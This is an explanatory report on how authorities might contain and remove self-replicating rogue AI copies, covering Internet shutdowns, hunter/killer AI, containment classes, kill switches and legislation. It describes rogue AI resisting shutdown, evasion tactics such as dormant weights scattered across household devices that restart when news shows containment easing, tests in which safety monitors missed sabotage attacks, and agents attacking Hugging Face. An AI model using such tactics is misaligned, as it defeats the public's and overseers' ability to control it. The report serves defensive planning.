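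A nuclear explosion high above the ground creates an electromagnetic pulse that can destroy electronics. At its strongest, the pulse would induce about 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long. But a windowless building with metal siding cuts the field to a tenth, and data centres may be well shielded. One explosion produces at least three-quarters of the maximum field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Copies elsewhere would survive, as would many in shielded buildings or in stored backups.

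Vermeer describes three ways to shut down the Internet. The first targets the system that networks use to exchange routing information. If the largest network providers all withdrew their routes at once, most of the Internet would become unreachable, but many of them are outside the United States.

Another plan is to disable the domain name system, which turns web addresses into numerical ones. Twelve organisations, nine of them based in the United States, run its 13 root servers. Most lookups would probably fail after about a day, once stored records had expired. But software can use numerical addresses directly, so the shutdown might barely affect a capable AI.

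The third plan is to disconnect undersea cables and internet exchange points, the buildings where networks exchange traffic. There are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would remain.

A partial shutdown would hinder copies that include their own model much more than copies that consist only of instructions and use a hosted model. If it slowed a 20-megabit-per-second connection to 1% of its normal speed, sending a compressed 14-gigabyte model would take six and a half days instead of an hour and a half, while sending 50 kilobytes of instructions would take two seconds. The shutdown would hinder the instruction-only copies mainly if it stopped them from reaching a hosted model.

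Vermeer's AI tools would spread from machine to machine. "Digital vermin" would use up computing power to keep it from rogue copies, and a "hunter/killer AI" would find and delete the copies. In the basic model, vermin that occupied a share *v* of the available computing power would reduce the number of successors per copy to *R*₀(1 − *v*). With *R*₀ = 5, the vermin would have to fill more than 80% of that computing power with useless work to bring the number below one, and keep doing so until somebody removed the rogue copies. If the vermin were switched off sooner, the machines would become available to rogue copies again, as devices protected by Hajime became vulnerable again after a restart.

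A hunter/killer AI would at least remove copies. It could also draw on whole data centres, while the rogue copies might have to scavenge for processors. Vermeer doubts whether people could give it enough freedom to win and still keep it under control. His assessments of all the options are mostly pessimistic:

| Option | Effect on copies | How long it must last | Collateral damage | Vermeer's verdict |
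|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | Might destroy unshielded machines below each explosion | Damage could be permanent, but survivors could spread again | Loss of power and communications, possible nuclear war | May not be viable |
| Withdrawing Internet routes | Separates copies but removes none | Until something else removes the copies | Severe disruption of finance, public safety and infrastructure | Feasible only with control of nearly all the largest providers |
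| Disabling domain names | Removes none, and copies may get around it | Until something else removes the copies | Similar disruption, beginning as stored records expire | More tractable, but possibly no serious barrier |
| Disconnecting exchanges and cables | Slows copying but removes none | Until something else removes the copies | Similar disruption, with some regions cut off | Technically infeasible at present |
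| Digital vermin | Deny computing power to copies | As long as copies might return | Loss of computing power, possible loss of control | Speculative |
| Hunter/killer AI | Could delete copies on machines it can enter | Until no copies remain | Possible loss of control | Speculative, but relatively promising |

Vermeer suggests layering these options, for example by sending out AI tools first and then restricting the Internet to limit further spread. The tools would have to go first because a shutdown would stop them from spreading too. It would also stop most software updates, and people would have to coordinate the clean-up without the Internet. He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against copies that have spread worldwide, and that governments should therefore concentrate on prevention and on planning with other countries before a crisis.

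The study leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, so its pessimistic conclusions apply to the stage when copies are already widespread. Vermeer thinks local measures would probably be better than an electromagnetic pulse when defenders know the targets.

### Containment and neutralisation

Shutting down the Internet would contain a rogue AI population but not eliminate it. Gruetzemacher (2026) bases the response plan in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* on this distinction. Containment stops the copies from operating freely, usually by cutting off things they need, such as data centres, networks or power. Neutralisation then removes the threat. He warns that if authorities lift containment before neutralisation is complete, they "reset the clock" to the conditions that existed before containment.

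His plan has three levels of containment:

- Class 0 affects at most a single facility, and includes closer monitoring and isolating a system.
- Class 1 restricts important infrastructure, for example by shutting down cloud regions or parts of a network.
- Class 2 shuts down critical infrastructure, including power, and could harm billions of people.

As a rule, he would use each level only when the incident threatens about as much damage as the containment would cause. He separates accidents, such as a runaway interaction between trading systems, from cases where an AI actively resists control. Accidents call for automatic circuit breakers that people can soon reset, like the ones that halt stock trading during a crash. Against an AI that resists, authorities would escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

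One of his scenarios is a swarm of moderately capable copies spread across cloud servers and household devices. Each copy would be unsophisticated, but the swarm would be hard to eradicate because it would be widespread and would keep copying itself and adapting. Class 1 measures might miss many of the copies, since these measures are designed for copies that depend on infrastructure authorities can identify and control.

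The plan relies heavily on verification, which Gruetzemacher leaves for future work. He gives one nearly certain way to neutralise a population, which is to keep some or all of the containment in place indefinitely and replace the computers and networks. He thinks governments would be unlikely to do this unless the damage was already close to threatening human survival.

### How long a hold must last

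Suppose that containment stops all copying among 10,000 copies, and defenders then find and remove each one after an average of ten days. The expected number of remaining copies falls below one after about 92 days. If 100 of the original copies (1%) are dormant and take an average of a year to find, containment would have to last about 4.6 years to reach the same point.

If authorities lifted the containment after one year, about 37 dormant copies would remain. With a weekly doubling time, these would grow back to 10,000 in about eight weeks. Without the year of containment, 100 copies would have reached that number in less than seven weeks. As with any one-off removal, the delay is short unless defenders use the time to make machines harder to take over. That may be difficult while the networks that deliver patches are down.

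Waiting for dormant copies to restart may not work either. Gruetzemacher imagines a copy that stores pieces of its weights on many household devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news. When news reports indicate that authorities are relaxing containment, the program restarts the copy. Silence during containment would then not be evidence that the copy is gone. Suppose authorities think there is a 50% chance that one copy survives. If a surviving copy had a 5% chance of revealing itself each week, 30 quiet weeks would lower their estimate to about 18%. If it would stay silent until containment ended, their estimate should remain at 50%.

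Stored copies disappear as people replace their devices. Suppose a dormant copy is split into 100 pieces and people wipe or discard 20% of the devices each year. If each piece is on only one device, the copy has almost no chance of lasting a year. With five devices for each piece, it has a 97% chance of lasting one year but only a 6% chance of lasting three. With ten, its chance of lasting three years is 93%. Defenders would not know how many devices held each piece, so they could not work out how long to wait.

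### The kill switches of September 2026

Cutting off copies early would avoid most of these problems. In September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, several companies were working on ways to do this. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out that powerful AI systems can't be shut down by unplugging one machine, because they run across many computers.

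OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Until it has them, its 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm should be short enough for a long attack like the one on Hugging Face to be interrupted, if the alert comes early.

Anthropic has concentrated on whether AI monitors can spot sabotage in the first place. In a test described in its risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, the monitors never caught half of 40 specially designed attacks in ten trials, and caught only eight every time. A METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring could disable or fool it with modest effort. But METR concludes that the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also covered his notes. An AI that has to plan in writing would be exposed in the same way if monitors read its plans.

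MuleSoft, owned by Salesforce, has a product called Agent Kill Switch that lets an operator stop a single request, an agent or everything in a customer's account. It blocks the credentials an agent needs for its work, and MuleSoft claims that this works even if the agent tries to evade it. The product would presumably be much less useful against a copy running elsewhere with credentials that the customer doesn't know about.

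In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed building an off switch into advanced AI chips so that they run only with a valid licence. Refusing to renew licences could stop copies on those chips, even copies that nobody had found. The think tank says that existing versions of the technology need better protection against tampering, and that countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate. Older chips would also stay in use. If owners replaced a fifth of their remaining unlicensed chips with licensed ones each year, it would take about seven years to cover 80%. Even then, small models could run without advanced chips, on phones and TV boxes.

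All four approaches work best while copies still depend on a company's servers, accounts or chips. A company that delays may lose that advantage, since a copy could use the time to obtain weights or hardware of its own.

### Who could give the order

A company can shut down its own models, but it is less clear when a government could force it to. In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to limit or shut down a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. A company could face penalties of up to $2 million a day for lacking the required switch and up to $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order.

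Lieu argues that the government has no defined risk thresholds and no option between inaction and a shutdown "felt around the world". Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security would consult the Director of National Intelligence and the Commerce Department, restrict the model first, and order a shutdown only as a last resort. The bill is pending in the House and will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027.

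Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that it remains dangerously unclear who would use powers to shut down AI, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. A shutdown order to a US company would do little about weights that people had already downloaded or copies that could switch to a foreign provider. Somebody would still have to find those copies and remove them from other people's machines.

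Officials might also lose time working out what they were dealing with. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior US national security officials during a global cyberattack. They learned only in the second round, about a week later in the game, that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it. Identifying the attacker emerged as a key need because other countries' responses would depend on it. A population that doubles daily would grow to 128 times its size during a week's delay.

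No country could clean up a worldwide population on its own without entering computers in other countries. Gruetzemacher expects a worldwide cleanup to require either cooperation or violations of sovereignty. Voluntary cooperation may fall well short, as it did against PlugX, even though that worm did not resist removal.

### Would ordinary policing be enough?

These plans may be excessive for the first rogue copies, which might generate obvious network traffic, reuse stolen passwords or run out of money. Hosting companies could then close their servers, payment companies could freeze their accounts, and police could handle the rest as they would a botnet. Gruetzemacher's scheme calls such cases "nuisance rogues". They resist shutdown and could do serious harm, but they lack the abilities or access that would make them hard to contain.

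METR's findings from early 2026 support this view. Agents were significantly weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and anticipating an opponent than at software engineering. Outside artificial tests, METR knew of no case in which an agent had taken an egregious action to gain long-term power. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July made little effort to hide.

Clumsy copies can still be hard to eliminate. People have to notice them first, and an agent that earns a modest income without obvious harm looks much like any other program that calls a language model. Policing also removes the least careful copies first. Suppose there are 1,000 copies, each making a new one every 20 days on average. Police remove 990 of them, and their descendants, after an average of five days. The other ten are more careful, and they and their descendants last an average of 50 days. The total falls to about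 34 by day 35, which looks like success, but it rises to about 4,000 by day 200, and nearly all of those copies are careful.

Policing would still be far less destructive than shutting down the Internet, and it would be most likely to succeed while agents remain poor at hiding. METR's assessment covered February and March 2026, and METR tentatively planned another for late that year.
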